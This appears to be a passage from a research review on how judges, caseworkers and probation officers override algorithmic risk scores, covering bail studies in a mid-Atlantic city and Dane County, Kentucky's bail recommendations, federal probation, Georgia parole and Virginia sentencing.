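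Comparing judges can narrow the range of possible misconduct rates even without fitting a line. Of Judge Cole's 100 defendants, 18 committed misconduct and 10 have unknown outcomes, so between 18 and 28 would have committed misconduct if all had been released. For Judge Dunn, the range is 11 to 41. If a third judge with 100 comparable defendants released 80 and 20 of them committed misconduct, the range for that judge would be 20 to 40. Because the defendants are comparable, the true rate should be the same for all three judges, apart from chance, so it lies between 20 and 28 per cent.

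Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, use this reasoning to derive the tightest limits that such data allow, and set out when researchers can obtain an exact figure. Suppose two judges see comparable defendants with the same recorded facts. If the lenient judge releases 10 more people per 100 than the strict one and sees 2 more cases of misconduct, their formula gives a misconduct rate of 2 in 10, or 20 per cent, for everyone with that record.

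The figure is right only if those ten extra people are typical. More precisely, the effect of being assigned one judge rather than another must be unrelated to hidden facts that affect risk. But judges often agree about the safest defendants and disagree about the doubtful ones, so the ten are probably riskier than average. Chen and colleagues call the conditions for an exact answer overly strong.

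An analyst can also narrow the range by limiting how much jailed and released people could plausibly differ in risk. Rambachan and colleagues build their method around such limits. In the example of 1,000 defendants recommended for release, an analyst might assume that the 120 in jail were riskier than the 880 released, but by no more than 10 percentage points. Then between 15 and 25 per cent of the 120 would have committed misconduct if released, and the rate under the score alone would be between 15 and 16.2 per cent, instead of between 13.2 and 25.2.

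The 10-point figure is hard to defend. Rambachan and colleagues suggest reporting instead how large the hidden difference must be to overturn a conclusion. They did this with loan applications to an Australian bank, where a credit score appeared to be more accurate for people with higher incomes. In the bail example, suppose officials think that only a risk of at least 40 per cent justifies jail. The 120 harsh overrides meet that standard on average only if the jailed defendants were at least 25 percentage points riskier than the released ones. People who know the court can then argue about whether its judges could detect a difference that large among defendants the tool had cleared for release.

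Sometimes even a wide range is enough to settle a question. Liu and colleagues devised a test for whether an agency could replace its algorithm with one that is more accurate for each of two groups and no less fair. Any replacement the test finds is better whatever the missing outcomes would have been.

### Randomising who sees the score

A trial like the one in Dane County avoids relying on differences between judges, because chance decides which cases come with a score. Ben-Michael and colleagues could therefore calculate the change in needless cash bail, though not the total. D’Amour shows that, in a simple trial, this takes only two figures that courts already keep: releases and misconduct. If $\ell$ is again the weight of one needless detention relative to one case of misconduct, then

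$$\text{change in cost} = (1+\ell)\times\text{change in misconduct} - \ell\times\text{change in releases}$$

where release, in Dane County, means a signature bond. Suppose that seeing the score leads a judge to release 6 more people per 100, and that misconduct rises by 1 case. If the two kinds of mistake count equally, $\ell$ is 1 and the cost changes by 2 − 6 = −4. The judge makes four fewer mistakes per 100 cases. The trial cannot show whether her mistakes fell from 30 to 26 or from 14 to 10, so a court could learn that the score helps without learning whether its judges decide well.

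Two conditions have to hold. First, the score must affect the defendant only through the judge's decision. This would fail if a judge told a defendant that he had been scored as likely to abscond and he came to court to prove the score wrong. Second, the score in one case must not affect the judge's decisions in other cases. A judge who learns from scored cases which factors raise the score may apply that lesson to unscored ones, which would make the two groups more alike than they should be and hide part of the score's effect. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed only first arrests to make the second condition more credible.

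The trial gives a range for how the score alone would perform, and the width of that range depends on harsh overrides. D’Amour calculates that, with data from a single group, the width is $(1+\ell)$ times the share of cases in which the judge detains someone the tool would release. In Dane County, the judge who saw the score required cash bail against its recommendation in 70 of 948 cases, or 7.4 per cent. If both kinds of mistake are weighted equally ($\ell = 1$), the range would be almost 15 percentage points wide. Lenient overrides don't widen it, because their results are recorded.

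Ben-Michael and colleagues narrow the range by using both groups at once. Suppose each group contains 100 people whom the tool would release, and the judge releases 70 of them. In one group, 66 of those released behave well and 4 do not, while in the other, 60 behave well and 10 do not. The groups are alike apart from chance, so at least 66 in every 100 such people would behave well if released and at least 10 would not. That leaves 24 unknown, compared with 30 when using either group alone.

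### Outcomes that the decision changes

In bail cases, the outcome is missing when the defendant is jailed, because jail makes most misconduct impossible. At a child protection hotline, the agency learns what investigators found after a harsh override, but the outcome is missing after a lenient one because nobody visits the home. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova studied 83,311 referrals, involving 47,305 children, that Allegheny County received between 2010 and 2014. They could tell whether a child went into foster care within 730 days only if the hotline had screened the call in.

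They also tested how much this gap could distort a tool. In an artificial version of the data, they made call workers correct about every report the workers confidently dismissed. A model trained only on investigated reports gave many of the dismissed ones risk scores that were too high. The usual accuracy check missed this error because it also used only investigated reports. In the real data, the model gave fairly low scores to the reports that workers confidently dismissed. This suggests the problem may not have affected the county's tool much, although it doesn't prove that the children in those reports were safe.

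When an agency closes a report without investigating, any harm to the child is less likely to appear in its files. Suppose that 100 families are equally dangerous and the agency investigates 50 of them. If 10 of the investigated families and 1 of the others lose a child to foster care, the supervisor who closed the other 50 reports seems to have chosen well, even if she chose at random. The opposite distortion is also possible. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues note that a social worker's visit may itself reduce the danger to a child, and the investigation can then look unnecessary.

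A second report about the same child is no better a measure, because an investigation can make one more likely, by bringing the family into contact with professionals who are quick to call the hotline again, or less likely, by solving the problem that prompted the first call. The hospital records that Grimon and Mills used avoid much of this problem, because a hospital will record a child's broken arm whether or not anyone has investigated the family. But the records still do not show whether a child who stayed well after an investigation would have come to harm without one, so the random choice of families also mattered.

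Schools know whether almost every student graduates on time, so they rarely have a missing label. But a flag may bring help, and the help may change the result. If a tool correctly predicts that a student will drop out and a tutor then keeps her in school, the flag counts as a false alarm. More effective help therefore makes the predictions look less accurate. This distortion is probably small in Wisconsin, where dropout flags seem to have made little difference to graduation.

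Helping flagged students also makes it hard to judge a counsellor who overrides some of the flags. Suppose the software flags 100 students, and the counsellor arranges tutoring for 80 but leaves out 20 because she believes they are already recovering. Tutoring cuts the share of the 80 who graduate late from 60 per cent to 40 per cent. Forty per cent of the students she left out also graduate late. She was right that they were at lower risk, but anyone reading the records sees the same rate in both groups and cannot tell what tutoring would have done for the 20. If it would have cut their rate to 20 per cent, four of them graduated late because of her overrides. If it would have made no difference, her overrides freed 20 tutoring places for other students.

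## Bail judges who depart from the recommendation

Judges in the mid-Atlantic city made outcomes worse, on average, by departing from the score. Angelova and colleagues studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges overrode 12 per cent of the tool's recommendations to release and 54 per cent of those to detain, or 18 per cent in all. Among the defendants they released, 15.9 per cent committed misconduct. The economists compared strict judges with lenient ones to estimate what detained defendants would have done if released. They concluded that following the score alone would have cut the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points without jailing more people, or about 300 fewer offences a year.

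Defendants' misconduct rates were 6.6 percentage points higher under judges near the worst end of the range than under those near the best end, though some of that spread is chance. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10 per cent did better, and they kept both figures when the *Review of Economic Studies* published the paper in 2025. A machine-learning model they built from the same recorded facts would have cut misconduct by a further 0.4 points and done better than 95 per cent of judges, so the city's simple points system already achieved most of the available gain.

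Angelova and colleagues also estimate that 69 per cent of judges did worse than they would have by releasing defendants at random. Random release would produce a misconduct rate of about 14.7 per cent, the estimated rate for all defendants, however many were released. The judges' actual rate was higher, at about 16 per cent, which means that the people they jailed were safer than the people they released. Of every 100 defendants, the judges released 83, and about 13.2 of those committed misconduct. If all 100 had been released, about 14.7 would have committed misconduct, so the 17 in jail would have accounted for only 1.5 of those cases, a rate of about 9 per cent.

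This calculation is sensitive to small errors. If the rate for all defendants were 15.7 per cent, one standard error higher, about 15 per cent of the jailed defendants would have committed misconduct, almost the same as the released ones. The standard error on the 69 per cent is 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be as low as 40 per cent. The 90 per cent from the comparison with the algorithm is more precise, with a standard error of 6 points.

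Angelova and colleagues point out that the judges did so badly that the city could lower its misconduct rate, the share of released defendants who commit misconduct, by releasing everyone. This would free about 1,950 more people a year, which they value at $58 million in earnings and government benefits. But the rate would fall only because more people would be released. The number of defendants who commit misconduct would rise from about 13.2 to 14.7 per 100 arrested.

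### What set the better judges apart

Angelova and colleagues tested whether the differences between judges were just luck by splitting each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. Among the 54 judges with at least 100 cases in each half, a judge who seemed to do 1 point worse than the algorithm in the first half did about 0.7 points worse in the second, on average, which would not happen if the differences were just luck.

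The economists then classed a judge as low-skill if there was at least a 90 per cent probability that she did worse than the algorithm, and as high-skill otherwise. Even a judge with an 85 per cent probability of doing worse would therefore count as high-skill. The high-skill group's misconduct rate was still 1.5 percentage points below the algorithm's on average, while the low-skill group's was 3.5 points above.

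A court would have struggled to identify the better judges from their backgrounds or how often they overrode the tool. They overrode it about as often as the others, and experience, gender, race, politics and legal training did not predict who they were. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group, but this may be a chance result. The economists tested eight traits one at a time, which gives roughly a one in three chance that at least one will look significant by accident.

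The two groups also used the recorded facts in much the same way. At each level of the risk score, they released nearly the same share of defendants. Both were 13 to 15 percentage points less likely to release someone on probation or parole than another defendant with the same score. The score already includes points for being on probation or parole, so both groups gave this fact more weight than it has in the tool.

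The groups differed in how they used information beyond the recorded facts. Angelova and colleagues trained a model to predict each group's decisions from those facts, then estimated what would have happened if the judges had always followed the modeled habits. The two groups' misconduct rates would have been almost identical, and both slightly higher than the algorithm's. The high-skill judges did better than the model of their own habits, so the extra information they considered must have helped them, while the low-skill judges did worse than the model of theirs. Habits in using the recorded facts explain only 0.7 points of the low-skill judges' 3.5-point shortfall, and habits in using other details from the bail report explain another 0.3. The other 2.5 points come from decisions that fit no pattern in the model.

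The low-skill judges were less willing than the high-skill judges to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although these facts did little to predict misconduct. They were more willing to release people charged with violence against an adult, or people whose reports listed an aggravating factor such as a threat to the community, even though both facts predicted misconduct.

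Low-skill judges also reacted to crimes unrelated to the defendant in front of them. Judges occasionally hear the case of someone arrested for a murder, rape or other serious violent felony while on pretrial release. Usually a different judge had released that person, and the case provides almost no information about the next defendant. Yet over the following four shifts, low-skill judges' release rate was 5.6 percentage points lower, while high-skill judges' rate hardly changed. A graph in NBER's summary of the research, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), shows the low-skill judges' rate falling by about 12 points at its lowest, two shifts after the event.

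Across all judges, release rates after such a case fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and by under 1 point for white defendants. Most of the extra detentions were harsh overrides of the tool's recommendations to release. Misconduct among released defendants barely changed, which suggests the judges were not detaining the riskier defendants, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a small benefit. Release rates returned to normal by the fourth shift, so the judges don't seem to have learned anything lasting from the case.

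Money bail may explain part of the low-skill judges' poor results. They were 10 percentage points more likely than high-skill judges to require it from defendants with the same score, and their results were especially poor when they did. The bail report contains nothing about a defendant's finances, so a judge who sets bail at $5,000 often can't tell whether the defendant will be able to pay it. Angelova and colleagues count anyone who fails to pay as detained. A low-risk defendant with no savings may therefore be detained while a high-risk defendant whose family can pay is released, which could help explain how a judge might do worse than releasing defendants at random.

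High-skill judges were more likely to attach other conditions to release. They ordered pretrial supervision 13 percentage points more often than low-skill judges, drug and alcohol conditions 9 points more often, and no contact with the victim 7 points more often. This makes their results harder to interpret. If supervision or treatment prevents misconduct, a judge who orders it will have a lower misconduct rate even if she is no better at predicting who is dangerous. Her discretion would still have improved outcomes, but a court that let the score decide whom to release could order the same conditions.

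The economists also surveyed 28 of the judges, asking how important 19 factors were in deciding whether to require money bail. High-skill judges were less likely to say they weighed demographic factors, especially race, and more likely to say they weighed mental health, substance abuse and what the defendant could afford. These answers fit the court records, but self-reports from 28 people are weak evidence, particularly about race.

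### Other aims the judges might have had

A judge who does worse than the algorithm at preventing misconduct may also have other aims. The city's law allows bail judges to aim only at preventing misconduct, but they may not always follow the law.

Judges may tolerate missed hearings to prevent serious crimes. Besides counting violent offences separately, Angelova and colleagues weighted each kind of misconduct by its estimated cost to society. By that measure, 91 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm. Among judges who were probably low-skill by the main measure, more than nine in ten also did worse than the algorithm by this one.

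Another possible explanation is that judges apply a gentler standard to some defendants. Suppose a judge, out of sympathy, releases teenagers with a 30 per cent risk but jails older defendants whose risk is above 20 per cent. Her overall results will look poor because some of the teenagers she releases are riskier than some of the older defendants she jails. Comparing her with the algorithm separately within each age group removes the effect of this double standard. Angelova and colleagues made such comparisons by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge. In every group, at least 74 per cent of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

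The fall from 90 to 74 per cent means that other aims may explain some of the overrides. The tests also can't detect sympathy for circumstances that the researchers didn't use to divide the cases, such as a defendant's job or young children. For such sympathy to explain the main result, however, most of the judges would have to be ignoring the law in a way that happened not to show up in any of these comparisons.

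### The trial in Dane County

In Dane County, Wisconsin, by contrast, researchers found that the judge made better decisions than the tool would have made alone. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the trial. A court employee numbered cases in the order they arrived, and staff gave the judge a printout only if the case number ended in an even digit. The printout showed the Public Safety Assessment scores, the criminal history behind them, and a recommendation of either a signature bond or cash bail. In every case, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and lawyers sometimes added details about the defendant's job, family or record.

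Ben-Michael and colleagues compared the judge's decisions with the tool's recommendations in 1,891 first arrests. The tool produced a recommendation for every case, including those where the judge never saw it.

| Tool's recommendation | Judge's decision | Cases without the score | Cases with the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 195 | 162 |
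| Signature bond | Cash bail | 89 | 70 |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| Total | | 943 | 948 |

The judge's decision differed from the tool's recommendation in 30 per cent of cases without the score and about 25 per cent with it, so the judge evidently gave the score some weight. But the judge required cash from about a quarter of defendants in both groups, so the score seems to have changed which people had to pay rather than how many.

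This reshuffling did not make the decisions more accurate. The judge's overall rate of mistakes was the same with and without the score.

By itself, the tool would have done worse than the judge. Ben-Michael and colleagues could calculate only a range for the tool's results, but the judge still made significantly fewer mistakes for both missed court dates and new violent arrests. The tool's extra mistakes were mainly requiring cash bail from people who would have behaved well without it. A large language model that the researchers tested on the same cases, in 2024 or earlier, also did worse than the judge.

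These results come from the first year of a trial that ran from the middle of 2017 to the end of 2019, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them to illustrate their method. Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) reported the final results to the county in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. They confirmed that the score influenced the court commissioners, who act as judges at these hearings. Among defendants with a new-arrest score of 5 out of 6, 45 per cent received a signature bond when the commissioner had the score, compared with 58 per cent without it. Most of the difference arose because commissioners who had the score more often required cash bail of $500 or less.

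Police arrested 28 per cent of defendants for a new offence in the group with scores and 27 per cent in the group without, a difference that chance could easily produce. Danser and colleagues also found no significant change in violent arrests, missed court dates, days in jail or racial disparities.

They suggest two reasons but stress that neither is certain. The first is that the tool sorted defendants poorly in Dane County, where people with high scores for failure to appear missed court only slightly more often than people with low ones. The second is that cash bail rarely changes what people do. The researchers estimate that only about 5 per cent of defendants would commit misconduct on a signature bond but not if they had to post cash.

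If that estimate is right, even perfect bail decisions could prevent misconduct by no more than 5 defendants in 100. Where the new-arrest score was 5, the commissioners moved 13 defendants in 100 from signature bonds to cash. If cash would deter about 5 per cent of those 13, the change would prevent misconduct by fewer than one defendant in 100, too few for the trial to detect.

The final report doesn't estimate how following the score alone would have turned out, so the finding that the judge did better than the tool is still based on the first year's cases.

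### Why both findings can be right

The studies used different tests. Angelova and colleagues asked whether judges choose better than the algorithm when both release the same number of people. Ben-Michael and colleagues compared the judge's decisions with the tool's recommendations as the county had written them. These were much harsher than the judge's decisions. The tool recommended cash bail in about 36 per cent of cases, while the judge required it in about 25 per cent.

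A harsher tool will tend to look worse by this test even if it ranks defendants just as well. Suppose that 30 of every 100 defendants would miss court on a signature bond, roughly the rate in Dane County, and that two officials each choose at random which of 100 defendants must post cash. The first demands cash from 25 people. On average, 17.5 of those demands are needless and 22.5 of the 75 people with signature bonds miss court, for a total of 40 mistakes. The second demands cash from 36 people. On average, 25.2 of those demands are needless and 19.2 of the 64 people with signature bonds miss court, for a total of about 44 mistakes. The second official looks worse but is no less skilled, because when most defendants would come to court anyway, each extra demand for cash is more likely than not to be a mistake.

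Harshness is penalised even more when the outcome is violent arrest, which is much rarer. The Dane County result is therefore good evidence against making the recommendations binding, at least if needless cash bail is considered as bad as misconduct, but it does little to show that the judge could tell risky defendants from safe ones better than the score could. Harshness was not the same issue in the mid-Atlantic city, because the tool would have released 84 per cent of defendants and the judges released 83 per cent.

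The tools probably differed in quality too, and a weaker score is easier for a judge to improve on. The mid-Atlantic city developed its tool from local cases and had updated it several times, and Angelova and colleagues found that it predicted misconduct nearly as well as their machine-learning model. The PSA is a national tool, and Danser and colleagues doubt that it worked well in Dane County.

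The judges may also have had different amounts of information. In the mid-Atlantic city, they had little beyond the bail report, and prosecutors almost never attended hearings. In Dane County, the judge had the police officer's account and could hear from lawyers on both sides. If overrides help only when the reviewer knows something relevant that the score leaves out, this difference alone could favour Dane County's judge.

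Dane County also had few decision-makers, so its results depend heavily on who they were. In the mid-Atlantic city, the best judges outperformed the algorithm but almost all the others did worse, so a study of a single judge could have reached either conclusion. Even a perfectly run trial in a small court can't show how judges in another county would perform.

Finally, the studies examined different decisions. Angelova and colleagues compared people who went home with people who stayed in jail, where misconduct is nearly impossible. In Dane County, many defendants who had to post cash did so and went home. In Imai and colleagues' data, 33 per cent of defendants with cash bail below $1,000 missed court, compared with 31 per cent of those with signature bonds. The judge may have required cash from people who were already more likely to miss court, so the comparison doesn't prove that cash has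 no effect. But it shows that "correctly" requiring cash from a risky defendant often failed to bring him to court.

### Recommendations as cover

A judge may also follow a recommendation because it protects her if something goes wrong. The best evidence for this motive comes from Kentucky, because judges there already knew each defendant's risk level when the legislature advised them in 2011 to waive money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants.

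Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used this change to test two theories. If a tool influences judges only by giving them information, the recommendation should have made no difference, because it added no information about any defendant. But if following a recommendation shifts some of the blame for a bad result onto whoever designed it, judges should have become more willing to waive money bail for the defendants it covered.

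Lenient decisions, meaning those without money bail, rose by about 50 per cent for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, compared with the trend for high-risk ones. The recommendation caused only part of this rise, because the same law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had been ignoring. To separate the two effects, Albright looked at defendants on either side of the line between low and moderate risk, where the risk level changes but the recommendation does not. The size of the jump in judges' decisions at that line, before and after the law, implied that judges had already been using the risk level in about 80 per cent of cases. After allowing for the cases in which they had not, Albright estimates that the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent among defendants close to the high-risk line.

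A second check used people charged with misdemeanours who had no earlier convictions, missed hearings or other risk factors. Any judge could see without a score that these defendants were low-risk. Yet after the law, the share who avoided money bail rose by about 15 percentage points.

An earlier version of *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* called the protection "reputational cover". Before June 2011, a judge who released a man who then committed a violent crime had made that decision alone, but after that date she could say that the state had advised the release.

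Albright observed judges' decisions rather than their motives, so protection from blame is only one explanation. Judges may have followed the recommendation because they respect the legislature, or because departing from any default takes effort. If they mainly want protection from blame, they should follow a lenient recommendation most often when a release could end in a newspaper story, and less often when the worst likely result is a missed hearing over a traffic charge. Respect for the legislature would affect both cases alike.

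Judges in the mid-Atlantic city also responded to recommendations. Angelova and colleagues found that release rates dropped by nearly 14 points where the tool's recommendation changed from release to detention, even though defendants just above and below that threshold had similar underlying risk. However, the new-arrest score shown on the report also rose from 5 to 6 there, so the judges may have been reacting to the score. They still released more than half of the defendants the tool recommended detaining, which meant giving up the protection from blame that following the recommendation would have offered, so fear of blame is unlikely to be their only motive.

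If judges do follow recommendations partly to protect themselves from blame, a low override rate is weak evidence that they agree with the tool. Some will follow advice they think is wrong. They will detain fewer people when the tool recommends release, because the recommendation gives them an excuse to be lenient, and more when it recommends detention, because leniency then becomes riskier for them than it was before.

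Megan Stevenson reported in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) that Kentucky's law changed how judges set bail at first, but that they then drifted back towards their old habits. The number of defendants released rose only slightly. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also conclude that risk tools in general have had at most modest effects on judges' pretrial and sentencing decisions. A trial that follows judges for only a few months after they start using a tool could overstate its influence.

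Judges also followed Kentucky's recommendation unevenly, which widened the racial gap in bail decisions. In an earlier paper, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Albright found that judges in counties with larger white populations responded more strongly to the new advice. Individual judges also overrode it more often for Black defendants at moderate risk than for similar white defendants. Suppose that before the law, judges waived money bail for 30 of every 100 white defendants at moderate risk and 25 of every 100 Black defendants, and that afterward they waived it for 60 and 45. Both groups are better off, but the gap has grown from 5 points to 15, even though the state gave the same advice for all of them.

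## Overrides in sentencing, probation and parole

Researchers have better evidence about overrides by probation and parole officers than about those by bail judges. Officers usually have to record each override, so researchers don't have to guess when an officer disagreed with the score. The people they supervise also stay in the community at every level of supervision, so police records show whether they were arrested, even after an override to stricter supervision. Prison sentences are harder to study because prison prevents most new arrests.

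### Federal probation in the United States

Cohen and colleagues studied 259,571 people whom federal probation officers first scored between August 2012 and July 2017, and checked whether police arrested them for a new crime within two years. Officers overrode the score in 27,480 cases, or 10.6 per cent. Just under half of these overrides were discretionary, and most of the others followed the policy on people convicted of sex offences. About 1 in 100 overrides lowered a person's risk level. Nearly half of the people moved up had started at the lowest level.

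Cohen and colleagues judged the overrides by the area under the curve (AUC), a standard measure of how well a score ranks people. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person whom police arrested had a higher risk level than a randomly chosen person whom they did not, counting a tie as half. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and random guessing has an AUC of 0.5. Among people with overrides, the AUC was 0.67 for the original levels and 0.56 for the adjusted ones. It fell from 0.66 to 0.51 for overrides under the sex offence policy, from 0.63 to 0.60 for those under other policies, and from 0.67 to 0.63 for discretionary ones.

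The sharp fall in AUC under the sex offence policy is weak evidence about anyone's judgement, because officers put 93 per cent of these people at the highest risk level. Most pairs of people therefore have the same risk level, so the AUC has to be close to 0.5.

The smaller fall for discretionary overrides is a better test of officers' judgement, but the AUC only compares people whose risk levels officers changed with each other. If officers had moved all of them up one level, the AUC would hardly have changed, even if they had picked the wrong people to move. Comparing them with similar people whose levels officers left unchanged is more useful. Cohen and colleagues matched the two groups on criminal history, work and education, drug use, age, sex, race, district and other factors. The table gives the share of each group arrested within two years. The last column is derived from the odds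 ratios that the researchers report for the matched groups.

| Level | People with discretionary overrides, by original score | The same people, by the officer's level | Similar people without overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7.4% | 9.7% | about 7% |
| Low/moderate | 20.6% | 7.6% | about 17% |
| Moderate | 29.3% | 18.1% | about 27% |
| High | 18.8% (32 people) | 21.7% | about 37% |

Officers seem to have had some ability to identify riskier people. Police arrested 20.6 per cent of the people whom officers moved up from the low/moderate level, compared with about 17 per cent of similar people who stayed there. But the arrest rates don't support treating the people they moved as at least a whole level riskier, as officers did. Police arrested 7.6 per cent of the people whom officers moved up to low/moderate, nearly all of whom had scored low. That was less than half the rate for people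 whose own scores put them at low/moderate. In an earlier sample of 58,524 assessments, Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten (2016), in *Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision*, also found that people with overrides had arrest rates similar to those of others at their original level.

The reasons officers recorded help to explain this. Substance abuse was the most common, cited in a quarter of cases, and more than half of the reasons concerned things the score already counts, such as drug use and criminal history. Cohen and colleagues call this double-counting. About 9 per cent of overrides cited location monitoring, which takes up an officer's time whatever the person's risk, so these overrides were not forecasts.

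Cohen and colleagues also review studies from Canada and Ohio, most of which found that overrides made predictions less accurate. Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo (2012) studied about 26,000 Canadian adults scored on the Level of Service/Case Management Inventory (LS/CMI). Officers overrode the score for 35 per cent of people convicted of sex crimes and 15 per cent of the rest, usually to raise it, and the adjusted levels predicted every measure of reoffending less well than the original ones. The same researchers found in 2015 that overrides reduced accuracy for both Aboriginal and non-Aboriginal people. Schmidt and colleagues (2016) studied 388 young Canadians scored on the youth version of the tool. Staff raised the risk level for 74 per cent of those with sexual offences and 42 per cent of the others, and never lowered it. These overrides also made the predictions less accurate.

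Accuracy can also fall when most overrides are lenient. Guay and Parent (2018) found this in another Canadian sample, where overriding 237 of 3,646 scores lowered the AUC. McCafferty (2015) found a drop in accuracy among 11,008 young people in Ohio, but it was small enough to be chance. Staff in both studies overrode only about 7 per cent of scores, so keeping overrides rare does not guarantee that they will improve accuracy.

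Some research is more favorable to professionals' judgment. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) concerns RisCanvi, the tool that Catalonia uses to assess prisoners before release. It cites recent work by Portela and colleagues, who found that assessments are most accurate when trained staff follow a structured method and can overrule the model. It also describes how a lenient override can fail even when staff are right. In several reported cases, prosecutors opposed parole by citing the original high score, although staff had lowered it and explained why.

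### Bad forecasts and useful supervision

These studies check officers' forecasts against later arrests, but officers often move people to a higher risk level in order to prevent arrests. If police never arrest a man whom an officer moved from low to high risk, his record doesn't show whether the officer misjudged him or the extra visits and drug tests kept him out of trouble.

Cohen and colleagues reject this objection because the overall arrest rate for people with overrides is 15.0 per cent whether they are grouped by original or adjusted level. This reply fails because both groupings contain the same people and the same arrests. Suppose that police would arrest 20 of 100 low-risk people under ordinary supervision. An officer moves all 100 to the highest level, and closer supervision cuts the arrests to 10. The arrest rate is then 10 per cent under either label, even though closer supervision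 prevented half of the arrests.

A stronger defence of their conclusion is that supervision would have had to prevent a large share of arrests for the officers' placements to be right. If officers were right to place people at low/moderate, supervision cut those people's risk from about 17 per cent to 7.6 per cent, preventing more than half of their arrests. It would have had to prevent about a third of arrests at the moderate level and about two-fifths at the high level. Effects that large are possible, but they are a lot to expect from closer supervision.

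Closer attention can also lead to more arrests, since an officer who visits more often may notice more offences. Punishment itself may do harm. *Compounding Injustice* (2020) criticises Pennsylvania's sentencing tool for treating reoffending as unaffected by the sentence. The paper cites a Michigan study that used the random assignment of judges to show that a prison sentence raised the probability of later imprisonment by 18 to 19 per cent. If closer supervision had a similar effect, the people whom federal officers moved up were even safer than their arrest records suggest.

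General arrests may not measure the harm that the sex offence policy is meant to prevent. Police arrested 13.6 per cent of the people whom officers moved under this policy, compared with 18.9 per cent of everyone in the study, but those figures include arrests for any felony or misdemeanour. Someone who is unlikely to steal a car may still be a serious danger to children. Schmidt and colleagues counted sexual reoffending separately and found that overrides made those predictions worse too, although only 204 of the young people in their study had committed sexual offences. The federal system has since told officers to finish a thorough background investigation before setting a supervision level for someone convicted of a sex offence.

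### Parole in Georgia

Assamidanov and Powell (2023), in *Striking a Balance*, judged harsh overrides much more favourably. Georgia's parole tool produces a score from 1 to 10 and recommends standard supervision for scores up to 5, high supervision for 6 to 8 and specialised supervision for 9 and 10. The researchers, one of whom works for the state's supervision agency, analysed 8,352 people released between 2013 and 2015 whose scores were next to one of these thresholds. Officers supervised 1,254 of them more closely than the tool recommended and 941 less closely.

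Within three years, police arrested 62 per cent of the people whose officers followed the tool, 55 per cent of those with harsh overrides and 63 per cent of those with lenient ones. After various adjustments for recorded differences, the arrest rate for people with harsh overrides was 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points lower than for those whose officers followed the tool. For people with lenient overrides, the estimates ranged from 1.1 points lower to 1.5 points higher, and none was statistically significant.

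Assamidanov and Powell conclude that harsh overrides reduced reoffending. Their conclusion depends on parole officers having been randomly assigned to parolees. They write that they introduced this random assignment themselves, but their data are past records, and they describe no lottery, rota or other procedure for assigning officers. They also don't test whether different officers had similar caseloads.

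Even random assignment of people to officers would not be enough, because each officer still chooses whom to override. The researchers would also have had to compare everyone assigned to strict officers with everyone assigned to lenient ones, as studies of bail judges do. Their regressions instead compare people who received overrides with people who did not, and include no information about officers.

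Those groups differed from the start. People with harsh overrides had more convictions for violence and had served longer in prison, but they were older and had fewer earlier arrests for drug and property offences. When Assamidanov and Powell adjusted for criminal history, the apparent benefit of supervision shrank from 8.0 to 6.0 points, which suggests that the people with harsh overrides had records that made a new arrest less likely. This casts doubt on the paper's argument that officers probably chose riskier people and that the true benefit may therefore be even larger than estimated. Officers may have been responding to how serious a new crime would be rather than how likely it was.

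The lowest estimate, 5.2 points, has a different flaw. It adjusts for supervision activities, such as drug tests and attendance at programmes. These come after the override and partly result from it, so adjusting for them may remove some of the effect the researchers want to measure.

Even if the Georgia result is taken at face value, an effect of that size is too small to make the federal officers' risk levels accurate. A fall of 5 to 8 points from about 62 per cent means preventing roughly one arrest in ten. Federal supervision would have had to prevent between a third and more than half of arrests.

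The result for lenient overrides may be more useful to an agency. People who received them had longer arrest records than those whose officers followed the tool, but police arrested them about as often afterward. Lighter supervision may have done no harm, or officers may have picked people who were doing better than their records suggested. The comparison can't separate these explanations, but it gives no sign that officers were reckless.

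### Leniency to young people in Virginia

Virginia's judges sometimes departed from a risk score for a reason that had little to do with prediction. In 2002 the state introduced a score for people convicted of drug, theft or fraud felonies who had no violent record and for whom its sentencing guidelines recommended jail or prison. Those with low scores were recommended for an alternative, such as probation. Judges could ignore this recommendation and sentence within the ordinary guidelines without explaining why.

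Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared defendants who were eligible for the score with those who were not, before and after its introduction. They found that judges responded to the score, but that it did not detectably improve public safety or reduce incarceration. Their *Online Appendix* (2023) estimates that incarceration rose by 1.0 percentage point and new felony convictions within three years rose by 0.8 points, with neither change distinguishable from zero.

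This is partly because the tool predicted poorly, with an AUC of 0.579. A machine-learning model that used many more facts reached only 0.591, probably because the defendants were so alike. Judges also often overrode the tool. In the working paper that preceded the published article, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) report that judges followed only 44 per cent of the recommendations for an alternative to jail or prison, and that this share gradually fell over the years. One Virginia judge told other researchers "I also don't go to psychics" when explaining his or her view of risk scores.

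Among defendants with similar scores and recommended sentences, judges gave those under 23 sentences that were about 23 per cent shorter than those of older defendants. Women's sentences were about 12 per cent shorter than men's, and Black defendants' sentences were about 12 per cent longer than those of other defendants. The working paper found no sign that judges were correcting the tool's mistakes, because a second risk score built from other recorded facts did not predict when judges departed from the first. Judges could still have learned something in court that neither score reflected.

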